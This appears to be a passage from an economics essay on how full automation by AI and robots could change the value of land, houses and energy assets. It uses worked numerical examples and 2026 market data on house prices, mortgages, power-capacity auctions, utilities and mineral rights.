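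Toda (2025), in *Land Bubbles Despite Non-Vanishing Rents*, defends the idea of a permanent bubble by pointing out that housing rent pays for both the building and the land. Suppose a tenant pays $20,000 a year for a house on a $500,000 plot, and the land's part of that rent falls from $8,000 to $1,000 while the total stays the same. Total rent is still 4% of the land price, but land rent has fallen from 1.6% to 0.2%. The usual rent-to-price ratios could therefore hide a land bubble, although Toda says economists need more evidence to tell whether one exists.

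British property law allows a more direct test of whether property prices include a bubble. A freehold lasts forever, while a leasehold eventually ends, so only the price of a freehold should include a permanent bubble. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel found no significant price difference between freeholds and extremely long leaseholds, and concluded that there were no large bubbles. Domeij and Ellingsen (2020), in *Rational Bubbles in UK Housing Markets*, object that leaseholders have the right to buy the freehold at favorable prices. The price of a leasehold could then include part of the bubble too, so similar prices do not rule out a large bubble.

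Full automation could remove any bubble in land prices. The buyers in Hirano and Toda's model are young workers, who would have no wages to save. Machine owners might buy the land instead, but they could also invest in more machines. *Global Characterization of Equilibria in Tirole's (1985) Model with a Dividend-Paying Asset* (2025) summarizes the condition that makes a bubble unavoidable: without the asset, the interest rate would be lower than the growth rate of the asset's rents, which would be lower than the growth rate of the economy.

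If the interest rate were 11% and the economy grew by 10% a year, land could not keep a resale premium, which is the part of its price that buyers pay only because they expect to resell it. The premium earns no rent, so it would have to grow by 11% a year to be worth holding, and it would eventually exceed the value of the whole economy. Buyers who understood this would not pay it. The premium could survive if interest rates stayed below growth, as they might in Maresca's second model. Higher interest rates could therefore lower land prices in two ways, since buyers would discount rents more heavily and might also stop paying for resale value.

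### Farmland, city land and other sites

Robots could reduce the cost of farming without making farmland more valuable. Suppose a good acre produces 80 bushels of grain a year and a poor acre 50, and each costs $500 a year to farm. If some of the poor land must be farmed to meet demand, and it earns no rent, a bushel must sell for $10 to cover the cost of farming it. The good acre then brings in $800 and earns $300 in rent. If robots cut the cost of farming to $200 an acre, competition reduces the price of a bushel to $4, and rent on the good acre falls to $120. That rent still buys 30 bushels, but less of anything whose price has not fallen.

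Farmland would be worth more if people had to farm poorer land than they do now, or if other users competed for farmland. Epoch AI, a research group, describes an extreme case in which a huge population of AI systems bids up the price of land and makes food expensive. It expects such scarcity mainly in the distant future, when technology is close to its physical limits. Until then, new methods could raise yields faster than demand grows. Demand for food is limited by how much people can eat, which is one reason farming's share of employment has fallen as countries have become richer.

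City land is valuable mostly because it is close to other people, and Trammell and Patel expect that advantage to matter less after full automation. Higher incomes may not offset the loss. *The regional variation of a housing boom* examined Austrian land prices between 2000 and 2018. Where the number of households grew one percentage point faster, land prices grew about 0.7 points faster. Land prices grew more slowly where incomes grew faster, although this could partly reflect poorer households moving out of expensive areas. The result gives little support to the idea that city land prices automatically rise with wealth, but Austrian incomes grew far more slowly than owners' incomes would under full automation.

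Denser construction could also make city land less scarce. Suppose people want 1,000 apartments in a district of 100 plots with room for ten apartments each, so every plot is needed. If the city then allows 50 apartments on each plot, 20 plots are enough, and the owners of all 100 have to compete for builders. Allowing taller buildings on every plot could therefore lower land prices, although an owner who alone received permission would gain a lot.

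Scenic land, which few households own, is probably the land most likely to stay scarce, because a new beach somewhere else is not a perfect substitute. Trammell and Patel suggest that the extremely rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but would have no interest in ordinary houses around Kansas City. If the bidders for a beach always spend the same fraction of their wealth on it, its price rises as fast as their wealth.

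Sites with the electricity and cooling water that data centers need could become valuable much sooner. Trammell and Patel note that American companies are building data centers in the Gulf states because of the oil there, not the local workforce. How long a site stays valuable depends on whether its capacity remains a bottleneck. Song shows that if better technology lets a fixed stock of computers do more and demand does not grow, their rent falls almost to zero. The rent persists if a hard limit on output still prevents people from getting as much as they want. A plot with a rare grid connection could likewise lose its premium once utilities build more lines, even though the plot is still unique. The value of mineral rights depends on similar questions about extraction.

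### Land as the safest asset

Land has advantages as a store of wealth. Hirano and Toda point out that it has practical uses, rarely wears out and is hard to steal, because every plot stays in one recognizable place. But these qualities help preserve the land itself more than its price, and its fixed supply matters to the price only if people need most of the land.

The United States has plenty of cheap land. According to Trammell and Patel, the price of the median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. The need for workers has limited where companies can build factories, but robot factories could operate in places where almost nobody lives. Trammell and Patel also suggest that some could operate in international waters or in space. The easier it is to move production, the less any one landowner can charge for a factory site.

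Solar power could eventually make even empty land scarce. Solar panels that turned a fifth of sunlight into electricity and needed no space between them could supply all the energy people use today from about 0.3% of the Earth's land. Ten times as much energy would take about 3% of the land, and a hundred times as much would take about a third. If energy use grew by 10% a year, it would increase tenfold in 24 years and a hundredfold in 48.

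Land rents could rise too late for today's buyers to earn the return they require. At a discount rate of 11%, someone who bought pasture and earned almost no rent for 48 years would need its price to rise about 150-fold, but the economy would have grown only 100-fold by then. Trammell and Patel also think that natural resources' small share of income might not rise much until solar panels and robot factories filled the world, which could take a long time.

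Planning law can keep land scarce even where there is physically enough of it. It can also prevent landowners from profiting from new demand. *How Do Urban Land Expansion, Land Finance, and Economic Growth Interact?* describes how local governments in China usually sell industrial land as cheaply as possible to attract companies, while they sell residential and commercial land to raise money. Demand from factories may therefore barely raise the price of industrial land, even in a fast-growing economy. An owner whose land is valuable because of a planning rule could lose that value if the government changes the rule. Landowners also cannot move their land to avoid a new tax.

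A fund that owned many kinds of land in many countries could spread these risks, although higher interest rates could still lower the price of all its holdings at once. Most households that own land have only the plot under their home, so the value of their land depends on demand for one location and the decisions of one local government.

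## Houses

The price of a house covers the building, the land, and the land's closeness to jobs and other people. Full automation would lower the value of existing buildings by making construction cheaper, and it would remove one reason to live near a city by ending paid work. Rich machine owners might pay more for land in a few pleasant places.

### Structure and site

*The Price of Residential Land for Counties, ZIP codes, and Census Tracts* (Larson, Shui and colleagues, 2019) uses millions of appraisals to estimate that land made up about 40% of the value of American houses, on average, between 2012 and 2019. At that share, a $400,000 house consists of a $240,000 structure and a $160,000 site.

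The structure is reproducible capital, so buyers will not pay more for it than an equally good new one would cost. If machines halve building costs, the structure is worth $120,000. The site then has to rise by 75%, to $280,000, for the owner to break even. In general, the site has to rise by

c(1 − s)/s

- c is the fraction by which building costs fall.
- s is the site's share of the house price.

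The table shows how this would affect a $400,000 house in different places if building costs halved. The land shares for low-share and high-share counties come from Larson and colleagues, and San Francisco County's 2020 share comes from the *AEI Land Price and Land Share Indicators* dataset.

| Place | Site's share | Value of structure | Rise in site value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
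| County with a low land share | 8% | $368,000 | 575% |
| US average | 40% | $240,000 | 75% |
| County with a high land share | 54% | $184,000 | 43% |
| San Francisco County | 71% | $116,000 | 20% |

Owners of new suburban houses are among the most exposed to falling construction costs. NAHB's *Cost of Constructing a Home in 2024* (2025), a survey by the American home builders' association, found that construction made up 64.4% of the average price of a new home and the finished lot only 13.7%. If construction costs halved, the lot would have to more than triple in value for the home to keep its value.

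Building costs have not been falling. Construction's share of the price in the NAHB survey was the highest since the series began in 1998. *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2023) reports that value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Robots that could do every construction job and make the materials would presumably reverse this trend. Until then, owners of existing structures face little risk from cheaper construction.

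Land has driven the short-term swings in house prices and most of their long-run rise. *The Price and Quantity of Residential Land in the United States* (Davis and Heathcote, 2007) found that land prices fluctuated more than three times as much as the price of structures.

### Nearness to jobs and people

Very little of a site's value comes from the soil. Trammell and Patel cite a price of about $920 an acre for Montana pasture, so a quarter-acre plot at that price would cost about $230. Almost all of the $160,000 in the example pays for the location, the roads and pipes, and the permission to build there.

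Part of a house's price pays for a shorter commute. Suppose a house saves one worker 20 minutes each way, 240 days a year, compared with a similar house farther out. That is 160 hours a year, worth $4,000 if the worker values an hour at $25. If the discount rate is 5 percentage points higher than the growth rate of these yearly savings, buyers would pay $80,000 more for the closer house.

If nobody commutes, that $80,000 disappears. If building costs also halve, the owner breaks even only if the rest of the site's value rises from $80,000 to $280,000, an increase to three and a half times as much.

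Remote work provides a mild test of how house prices change when people have less need to live near their jobs. According to the OECD, the difference in house prices between central and outlying areas has shrunk in large urban areas since the start of the pandemic, especially where it was large before, but not in smaller urban areas. Remote workers still had jobs, and many still went to the office on some days, so full automation could have a larger effect.

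People also live in cities for company and entertainment. *Urban Revival in America* (Couture and Handbury, 2020) found that young American graduates moved toward city centers after 2000 largely to be near restaurants, bars and gyms. That part of a site's value could survive the end of work, or even grow if people had more free time. But it depends on residents having money to spend, because a neighborhood loses much of its appeal if its restaurants close.

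House values are at greater risk in cities that depend on a single industry. Glaeser and Gyourko's *Urban Decline and Durable Housing* (2005) explains why such cities shrink slowly. Houses last for decades, so when jobs disappear, prices can fall below the cost of construction, and some people stay because housing is so cheap. In Detroit and similar cities, owners lost value on the building as well as the land, even though construction costs had not fallen.

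The richest buyers already compete for a small number of unusual homes. Michigan Public's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* (2026) reports that the market analyst Jonathan Miller counted about 45 American home sales of $50 million or more in 2025. When he began tracking them about 12 years ago, there might be one every three months. Inflation explains some of the increase, because it pushes more homes over a fixed threshold, but not nearly all.

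### Whether ordinary houses would gain

Trammell and Patel argue that a cheap house is almost the worst kind of capital to own during a leap in automation. It plays no part in making or running computers, robots or power plants, so companies would have no use for it. The very rich would not want it either, and a city location would be worth less, for the reasons given earlier. That would leave the owner with an aging building that provides "mediocre outdated housing." Because poorer families hold a larger share of their wealth in housing, they would fall further behind.

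Planning limits are the most important reason this could be wrong. If a city allows no new houses and building costs halve, buyers still compete for the same homes and still pay $400,000 for the one in the example. The structure now costs $120,000 to replace, so the site is worth the other $280,000. The owner breaks even without any increase in demand. If builders can instead add similar houses on $160,000 sites nearby, competition reduces the price of the whole house to $280,000.

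Recent American prices fit this reasoning. Sen (2026), in *What a Bad 2027 for Housing Would Look Like*, points out that rents and house prices fell in much of the South and parts of the West, where builders had added the most homes. Rents and prices mostly did not fall in the Northeast and Midwest, where builders had added few homes, even though mortgage rates rose everywhere.

But planning limits keep a house expensive only if people want to live in that place. Many families accept high prices in restrictive cities because the jobs are there. Without jobs, they could move to towns that allow construction, and the limits would protect the home values of fewer owners.

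Governments could also sustain demand for housing by replacing lost wages with regular cash payments. Fack (2006) found that each extra euro of housing benefit in France raised the rents of new claimants by 78 cents, because the supply of homes responded little. Unrestricted cash would probably raise rents less, since people could spend it on other things or move to a cheaper town.

Richer households usually want more space, but the effect on house prices depends on how many households get richer. Suppose spending on housing rises with income to the power of two thirds, so that a family with eight times the income spends four times as much. If 1,000 families each spend $20,000 a year on housing and their incomes all triple, their total spending roughly doubles, from $20 million to about $42 million. If all their original income goes to a single owner instead, that owner spends 100 times as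 much as one family did, or $2 million. Total spending falls by 90%, and most of the remaining money is spent on mansions.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The relationship between robotics and housing prices* that one more industrial robot per 10,000 workers raised house prices in Chinese cities by about 3%. They attribute this to changes in the local labor market and in the supply of land. But Chinese factories still needed many workers, so the result applies to partial automation, in which robots make a city more productive but people there still earn wages.

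Trammell and Patel's argument is therefore strongest for an ordinary house in a place that allows construction and where people live mainly for work. It is much weaker for a house in a city with strict planning rules, good weather and widely shared income.

### From lost wages to lower prices

Most buyers repay their mortgages from wages, so job losses could lower house prices long before robots make construction cheap. Lenders might start lending less before the job losses happen. Suppose a lender lets a family with an income of $90,000 spend 28% of it, or $2,100 a month, on mortgage payments. At an interest rate of 7%, that pays for a 30-year loan of about $316,000. If the lender expects the family's wages to last only ten years and wants the loan repaid by then, the same payment supports a loan of only $181,000. Buyers who depend on borrowing would have to offer much less, even if they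 still had jobs.

Some people stop paying their mortgages after they lose their jobs. *Can't Pay or Won't Pay?* (Gerardi, Herkenhoff and colleagues, 2018) used American survey data from 2009 to 2013 and found that job loss raised the likelihood of default as much as a 35% drop in home equity did. An earlier version of the study found that households with an unemployed head were about three times as likely to default as those with an employed head. Most households with an unemployed head still kept paying, including more than 80% of those with less than a month of savings. They may have expected to find work again, and people would have little reason to expect that after full automation.

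Falling house prices make a job loss more likely to end in default. A family that loses its income can sell the house and repay the loan if the house is worth more than the debt. If the family in the example owes $320,000 and the price of its house drops from $400,000 to $280,000, a sale no longer covers the debt. *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (Ganong and Noel, 2023) found that among defaults by borrowers who owed more than their homes were worth, 6% resulted from negative equity alone, 70% resulted from events such as a loss of income alone, and 24% required both.

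Forced sales then reduce the prices of other homes. *Forced Sales and House Prices* (Campbell, Giglio and Pathak, 2011) reports that foreclosed houses in Massachusetts sold for 27% less on average than similar ones, and that each foreclosure lowered the price of a house about 80 meters away by roughly 1%. At a 27% discount, the lender in the example would recover about $204,000 of its $320,000. Such losses give lenders a reason to make fewer loans.

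The decline of American manufacturing shows how local prices respond when wages fall. Feng, Jaimovich and colleagues (2022), in *Location, Location, Location*, used tens of millions of home sales and found the following:

- Between 2001 and 2006, house prices grew 4.7 percentage points a year more slowly in areas where manufacturing's share of jobs was 10 points higher.
- A 1% difference in wage income led to a difference of about 0.77% in house prices.
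- The cheapest third of homes did worst, because many factory workers lived in them. Between an area with a fairly high manufacturing share and one with a fairly low share, yearly price growth differed by 4.6 points for the cheapest third and 3.0 points for the most expensive third.
- By 2015, the effect on average prices had faded, but the cheapest homes were still behind.

If the same relationship held for much larger losses, house values would fall by about two fifths in a city where wages fell by half. That estimate goes far beyond the data, because the rest of the country kept its wages, and house prices were still rising in many of the areas that fell behind. Automating office work might also reduce the value of more expensive homes than the loss of factory work did.

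National unemployment and house prices have no fixed relationship. The table uses the official unemployment rate and the Case-Shiller national home price index, which is not adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Unemployment rate | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| April 2000 to June 2003 | 3.8% to 6.3% | rose by more than a quarter |
| May 2007 to October 2009 | 4.4% to 10.0% | fell by about a fifth |
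| February to April 2020 | 3.5% to 14.8% | rose by about 10% over the year |

Before the 2007–2009 recession, lenders had made many loans that borrowers could not afford, and falling house prices helped cause the unemployment. In 2020, the government sent households money and let most borrowers postpone mortgage payments, while interest rates fell. Even in the earlier recession, longer and more generous unemployment benefits prevented more than 1.3 million foreclosures, according to Hsu, Matsa and Melzer's *Unemployment Insurance as a Housing Market Stabilizer* (2018).

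Temporary help worked in these cases because most people eventually found jobs again. If wages never returned, postponing payments would only delay defaults, and governments would have to keep paying.

### House prices in 2026

Mortgage rates rose above 7% in the fall of 2026. At 7%, a 30-year loan of $320,000 costs $2,129 a month, compared with $1,349 for someone who borrowed the same amount at 3% a few years earlier. Sen estimates that the rise in rates in July and August made homes about 7% less affordable for buyers who need a mortgage. Sales fell and more sellers cut their asking prices, but new listings did not increase.

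Sen expects few forced sales even if an AI bust caused a recession, because tens of millions of homeowners have a cheap mortgage or none. This expectation is reasonable for an ordinary recession, but less reasonable if wages ended permanently.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, the prices of expensive and cheap homes have diverged. Redfin's *Bay Area Luxury Home Prices Have Jumped 13% Since Launch of ChatGPT* groups zip codes by their typical home price. Between 2020 and 2022, prices grew by close to 20% in every group. Between 2023 and 2025, they rose by 13.4% in the most expensive zip codes and 6.3% in the next group. *AI is quietly splitting the housing market in two* (Angelo, 2026) reports that they fell by 3.8% in the cheapest zip codes.

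Redfin, a property brokerage, infers that AI wealth caused the split because it found no such split in New York, Los Angeles or Seattle, but it describes the analysis as "not causal." Higher mortgage rates could also have widened the gap, since they matter most to buyers of cheaper homes. Angelo adds that many of the cheapest homes need repairs or are apartments with high monthly fees.

Estimates of how fast San Francisco house prices have risen vary by measure. The Case-Shiller and Zillow figures are from Carbonaro, and the median is from Once (2026), in *This housing market is running out of homes*.

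| Measure | Area | Rise over one year |
|---|---|---|
| Case-Shiller index, September | San Francisco metropolitan area | 3.7% |
| Redfin median sale price, July | San Francisco metropolitan area | 6% |
| Zillow typical home value, October | City of San Francisco | 17.2% |

The Case-Shiller index compares repeated sales of the same homes, whereas a median also rises when more of the homes sold are expensive. Zillow's figure leaves out the suburbs. Nationally, the Case-Shiller index rose by 2.1%. Most of these data predate the fall in AI shares that began in October, which could reduce what wealthy buyers can pay.

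San Francisco's boom is evidence about how money made by AI companies' employees and investors affects housing. Before Anthropic went public, Redfin estimated that Anthropic employees' shares were worth about $63 billion after tax, enough to buy around 39,000 homes at the local median price of $1.6 million. Veiga (2026) reports in *AI boom heats up Bay Area housing market* that wealthy buyers in other cities are also less affected by mortgage rates, and that many pay cash from selling shares. The median price of American luxury homes rose by 4.3% in the first half of 2026.

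Automation itself would have the opposite effect on most buyers, because it would take away their wages. Seattle's housing market may be an early sign of this. Its median price fell by 4% in the year to July, and it had 65% more sellers than buyers, according to Once. Amazon, Microsoft and other local employers had cut thousands of jobs, and workers who feared losing theirs put off buying. It is unclear how many of those jobs AI had replaced, because companies also cut staff for other reasons.

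Cities with many office jobs exposed to AI have not declined as a group. Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* measures exposure by the share of local jobs that AI could affect, including jobs it would make more productive. Olp (2026) reports in *AI driving deep divergence across real estate markets* that the places most exposed to job displacement are also seeing the strongest demand for commercial property from AI companies. In New York, which has a very large number of office jobs, house prices rose 5.8% in the year to September.

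The main effect of automation on housing has probably not begun. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists found no wave of AI layoffs by November and expect a larger effect only after 2027. House prices in 2026 therefore reflect an economy in which AI makes some people rich while almost everyone else still has a job.

### Why a lower price is not an equal loss

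A family that lives in its own house is its own landlord, so a rise or fall in rents doesn't change what it pays to live there. Sinai and Souleles (2005), in *Owner-Occupied Housing as a Hedge Against Rent Risk*, found that Americans value this protection. In cities where rents fluctuated more, people who expected to stay for a long time were more likely to own, and buyers paid more for a house relative to its rent.

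If the price of the house in the example falls from $400,000 to $280,000, the owner's net worth drops by $120,000, but the house still provides the same shelter. The table shows what an owner without a mortgage loses if all house prices in the area fall by 30%.

| Owner's plan | Effect of the fall |
|---|---|
| Stay for life | Same housing, but heirs receive $120,000 less |
| Move to a similar house nearby | No loss |
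| Move to a house nearby that used to cost $600,000 | Pays $60,000 less to upgrade |
| Sell and rent nearby | $120,000 less from the sale, partly offset if rents also fall |
| Move to a city where prices did not fall | $120,000 less to spend |

Owning a home protects a household most if automation makes the area more expensive. In the city of San Francisco, the typical asking rent rose by about 26% in the year to October 2026, to $4,820 a month, according to Carbonaro. A new tenant would pay almost $12,000 more per year than one who signed a lease a year earlier, while existing homeowners would pay no more for housing. A homeowning family that lost its wages could stay in a neighborhood where machine owners were bidding up prices, or sell its house to them.

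A homeowner without a mortgage still needs some income. Property tax, insurance and repairs might cost 3% of the home's price each year, or $12,000 for the house in the example, and the tax could rise with the value of the land.

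## Energy assets

Machines that replace workers use energy, so demand for power rises as automation spreads. Owners of energy assets gain from this only while others cannot build enough new supply to meet demand. Power plants and grid connections take years to build, so these owners could earn scarcity rents for a while even if energy eventually becomes very cheap.

### The energy cost of machine labor

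If machines can do all work, the lowest possible cost of labor is the cost of the energy a machine needs, as Epoch AI points out. Suppose a machine does one person's work and draws one kilowatt, about as much as a small electric heater. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs 10 cents an hour.

If such machines replaced the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers and ran day and night, they would use about 30,700 terawatt-hours of electricity a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). The International Energy Agency forecasts in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* that the whole world will use that much electricity in 2027.

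Real machines could need much more or much less energy. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen by at least 90% a year. But making videos or completing long tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

Electricity is still a small part of the cost of AI. An advanced data center costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt of capacity, five to ten times as much as a nuclear plant, according to the IEA's report *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026). Spread over five years, $45,000 per kilowatt comes to $9,000 a year, while a year of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $900. If the price of power tripled, the total cost would rise by only 18%. Data-center companies would therefore pay a lot for power to keep their chips from sitting idle, which helps anyone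 who already has power to sell.

### High prices and the value of a power plant

The eastern United States shows how a shortage can enrich the owners of existing power plants. PJM Interconnection runs the grid for more than 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., an area that includes Virginia's data-center cluster. It holds auctions in which plant owners are paid for promising to have their plants available when demand peaks. They receive this payment on top of what they earn from selling electricity.

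| Year of supply, starting in June | Price per megawatt per day |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 |
| 2025 | $269.92 |
| 2026 | $329.17 |
| 2027 | $333.44 |
| 2028 | about $325 |

The 2025 and 2026 prices come from the American Public Power Association, and the 2027 price from PJM (2025). The last three prices reached a cap set by regulators. In the July 2026 auction, PJM still secured 6,831 megawatts less than it needs for reliable service, according to PJM (2026). Without the cap, the price would have been $554.72, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. The cap therefore lowered the price plant owners could charge by about two fifths.

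Expected demand from data centers was a major cause of the high prices, according to the market's independent monitor. The IEA also blames delays in connecting new plants and a rule change that gave some gas plants less credit for reliability.

A plant that can reliably supply 1,000 megawatts will receive about $119 million for the year starting in June 2028, compared with $11 million four years earlier. How much the extra $108 million a year adds to the plant's value depends on how long it lasts. At a discount rate of 10%, it adds about $270 million if it lasts three years, $660 million if it lasts ten and $1 billion if it lasts 30.

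Demand has grown rapidly in Texas without such a price signal. Requests to connect data centers and other large users there grew from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts, and one gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Yet in March 2026, the price of Texas electricity for future delivery was fairly flat through 2030. Traders apparently expected that companies would abandon many of these projects and that new solar farms, wind farms and batteries would supply the rest.

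### How quickly supply could catch up

In November 2026, the IEA projected that data centers would use about 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Data centers used 485 TWh in 2025. In April, the agency had projected 950 TWh for 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity.

Data centers would need about 100 TWh more each year, far less than the expected new supply. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that renewable sources will add about 1,000 TWh a year, including more than 600 from solar panels. The shortage is mostly of reliable power in particular places. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centers would together need more power than the whole market's current peak, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*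 (2026), a Chinese report on the IEA's projections.

A company can build a data center in one or two years. The IEA gives much longer waits for the equipment that powers it:

| Equipment | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbine | about 5 years |
| Grid connection | up to 5 to 10 years in many places |

Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, but manufacturers are responding cautiously because they remember years of weak orders. Siemens Energy plans to raise its yearly output from 17 gigawatts in 2024 to 30 by the end of the decade, mostly in its existing factories.

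The shortage could end sooner if data centers used less power at peak times. The IEA calculates that existing power systems could serve all the data centers it expects by 2035 if these drew less power from the grid for about 9 to 88 hours a year, which they could do by running on batteries. Payments for peak capacity, like those in the PJM auctions, are therefore among the less secure energy rents, although few operators have been willing to pause expensive chips.

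Full automation could raise energy demand far above the International Energy Agency's projections. The agency estimates that faster economic growth from AI would add only 1 to 4% to world energy demand by 2035. But in its central scenario, AI adds less than one percentage point a year to income growth in major economies. Output grows many times faster in models of full automation.

### Energy shares since 2022

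Investors have not treated energy companies in general as winners from AI. The table shows the IEA's figures for the change in total market value between December 2022 and January 2026.

| Group | Change |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | more than +70% |
| US utilities in areas with many data centers | about +38% |
| Other US utilities | +17% |

Changes in market value leave out dividends, which are fairly high for utilities, and include money that companies raised by selling new shares. Dividends of 3 to 4% a year would add about 10 percentage points, which is not enough to close the gap.

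Companies that sell power at market prices did much better. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, shares in Vistra rose about sixfold, and shares in Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, rose about 2.6-fold. These gains depended on expected demand. On January 27, 2025, Vistra's shares fell 28% and Constellation's fell 21% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to need much less computing power.

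The IEA also tested whether energy shares moved more closely with AI shares after ChatGPT came out. The link strengthened most for American nuclear companies and makers of gas turbines and grid equipment. For most other groups, including utilities, it did not change significantly. Equipment makers' gains might not last, because they can build more factories.

### What households can own

**Oil, gas and uranium producers.** New uranium mines often take more than ten years to open, and pipelines and export terminals take several, but American companies can drill new gas wells within months. Gas producers can therefore lose their rents quickly. The US price of natural gas fell from about $13 per million British thermal units in July 2008 to less than $2 in April 2012 because new drilling methods had opened up shale rock. American gas output grew by about two thirds between 2008 and 2020, yet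 Chesapeake Energy, a leading shale producer, went bankrupt that year.

Uranium might stay expensive for longer during a rush to build reactors. Uranium makes up a small part of the cost of nuclear power, so reactor owners would keep buying it even at a much higher price. Oil has the weakest link to automation, because power plants burn very little of it. Energy producers can also gain for reasons unrelated to automation. In 2026, the disruption of shipments through the Strait of Hormuz drove gas prices in Asia and Europe to their highest levels since the 2022–23 energy crisis, according to the IEA.

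**Regulated utilities.** The law usually gives one company the right to run the local grid, and this protection could last indefinitely. In return, regulators limit its profit. Suppose a utility owns $10 billion of equipment, shareholders paid for half of it, and regulators allow them a 10% return on that half. The utility earns $500 million a year whether power is cheap or expensive. If this profit doesn't grow and investors require an 8% return, the shares are worth $6.25 billion. If interest rates rise and investors require 12%, the shares are worth $4.2 billion until regulators allow a higher return.

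A utility can increase its profit by building more, but it has to raise money to do so, and the data centers it builds for might never open. Regulators or utilities in 24 US states have approved or proposed protections, such as deposits, exit fees and minimum bills lasting up to 20 years. The IEA expects these measures to protect utilities but is less sure that they will protect other customers, so households could end up paying for unused power lines.

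Owners of **plants selling at market prices** gain the most from a power shortage, and the waits for turbines and grid connections suggest that some could keep gaining for five to ten years. Existing nuclear plants have another advantage because new reactors take so long to build. From 2024 to early 2026, AI-related companies signed contracts for 7.1 gigawatts of nuclear power, some lasting up to 25 years. These contracts protect owners if power later becomes cheap, but limit their gains if prices rise further. Technology companies have also made looser agreements for 45 gigawatts from small reactors, the first of which should open around 2030.

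**Mineral rights.** In the United States, a landowner can own the oil, gas or metals underground and lease them to a company for a fraction of its sales. Suppose a company sells $10 million of gas a year, spends $6 million on production and pays the landowner 20%. The table shows what each receives if the gas price falls by 30%, and if robots also halve production costs.

| | Landowner | Company |
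|---|---|---|
| Before | $2 million | $2 million |
| Gas price falls | $1.4 million | −$0.4 million |
| Gas price and production costs fall | $1.4 million | $2.6 million |

The landowner doesn't pay for drilling, so they don't benefit directly when it gets cheaper. As in Ricardo's theory of rent, a deposit earns more than others only because the others cost more to use, even though nobody can reproduce it. Its rent lasts until cheaper deposits or other energy sources meet demand, or the deposit runs out.

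**Rooftop solar.** Installers can add panels within months, so a shortage would not raise the value of existing panels for long. Suppose a family pays $24,000 for panels and uses all 10,000 kilowatt-hours they produce each year. At a grid price of 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, the family saves $1,800 a year, and if that price doubles, it saves $3,600. If robots later install the same system for $8,000, the old panels add at most $8,000 to the value of the house, but they still lower the family's power bill. Owning panels, like owning a home, does more to protect a family from higher living costs than to preserve its wealth. The savings are smaller if the family sells much of its power to the grid at a low price, or if the utility charges more for the connection.

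### If robots can build energy supply cheaply

Solar panels, reactors and power lines are reproducible capital. If robots could make and install them cheaply, the price of energy would fall to the cost of new supply and scarcity rents would disappear.

Suppose a solar farm costs $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity, produces 2,000 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt each year, and lasts 30 years. Ignoring upkeep and storage, it has to sell power at about 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour to give investors a 6% return. If robots cut the construction cost to $200 per kilowatt, the required price falls to 0.7 cents, or to 1.2 cents if investors also start requiring a 12% return. Someone who had just built a farm at the old cost would lose about four fifths of the investment, even if the world used far more energy.

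Robots are not yet ready for this. According to the IEA, humanoid robots for industry cost at least $100,000, and some robots work for only one or two hours per charge. To last a full shift, they would need batteries that store about twice as much energy for their weight, which would take around ten years to develop at the current rate of improvement. Even with capable robots, construction would have to wait for building permits.

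### If sites, minerals or heat set the limit

Energy could also stay expensive if something robots cannot make put a hard limit on output. Owners would keep earning rent only while that limit lasted, as with computing power in Song's model. In one of Song's simulations, such a limit raised the rent by more than a third, because users bid up the price while production costs fell.

Suitable sites could be such a limit, as the discussion of land explained. Minerals could be another, since power lines need copper and a new mine can take more than a decade to open. Mine owners could earn large profits in the meantime. But high copper prices would encourage manufacturers to use aluminum instead, and cheap energy would let miners process poorer ore, so these profits would probably shrink over time.

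Heat is a more distant limit, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. The world uses about 20 trillion watts, which is too little to warm the planet noticeably. A hundredfold increase, which would take 48 years at 10% growth a year, would add roughly 4 watts per square meter of the Earth's surface. That is about the same as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which would eventually warm the planet by around 3°C.

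This limit on heat applies mainly to nuclear and fossil energy, because solar panels mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. It would therefore make land for panels more valuable. The rent from permits to release heat would go to whoever received them if governments gave them away, or to the public if governments auctioned them. Moving production into space would weaken the limit.

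### Why reserves could lose their value

Oil, gas and coal could stay in the ground even if energy use soared, because people could get the energy from other sources. A modern gas plant needs about 7 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas to produce a megawatt-hour. If solar power cost 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour including storage, the plant could compete only if gas cost less than about $1.70 per million Btu. Power companies would not buy gas that cost $2 per million Btu to extract, however much electricity they sold.

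Suppose a gas company has reserves that will last 40 years and earns $200 million a year from them. At a discount rate of 10%, the reserves are worth about $1.96 billion. If solar power makes the gas unprofitable after ten years, three quarters of it stays underground, and the reserves are worth $1.23 billion, or 37% less. Their value falls by less than three quarters because buyers already put a low value on distant income. But if the company had borrowed $1.5 billion against the reserves, it would owe more than they were worth.

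An energy shortage can bring such losses sooner. *Is the Energy Crisis Accelerating the Clean Energy Transition?* (Boshell, 2026) reports that the 2026 crisis is speeding up clean electrification in some countries while encouraging others to rely more on fossil fuels. Owners of reserves earn more while prices are high, but customers who switch to solar power and batteries may never buy fuel from them again. Governments could also strand reserves by restricting carbon emissions, unless capturing the carbon became cheap.

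## Pensions

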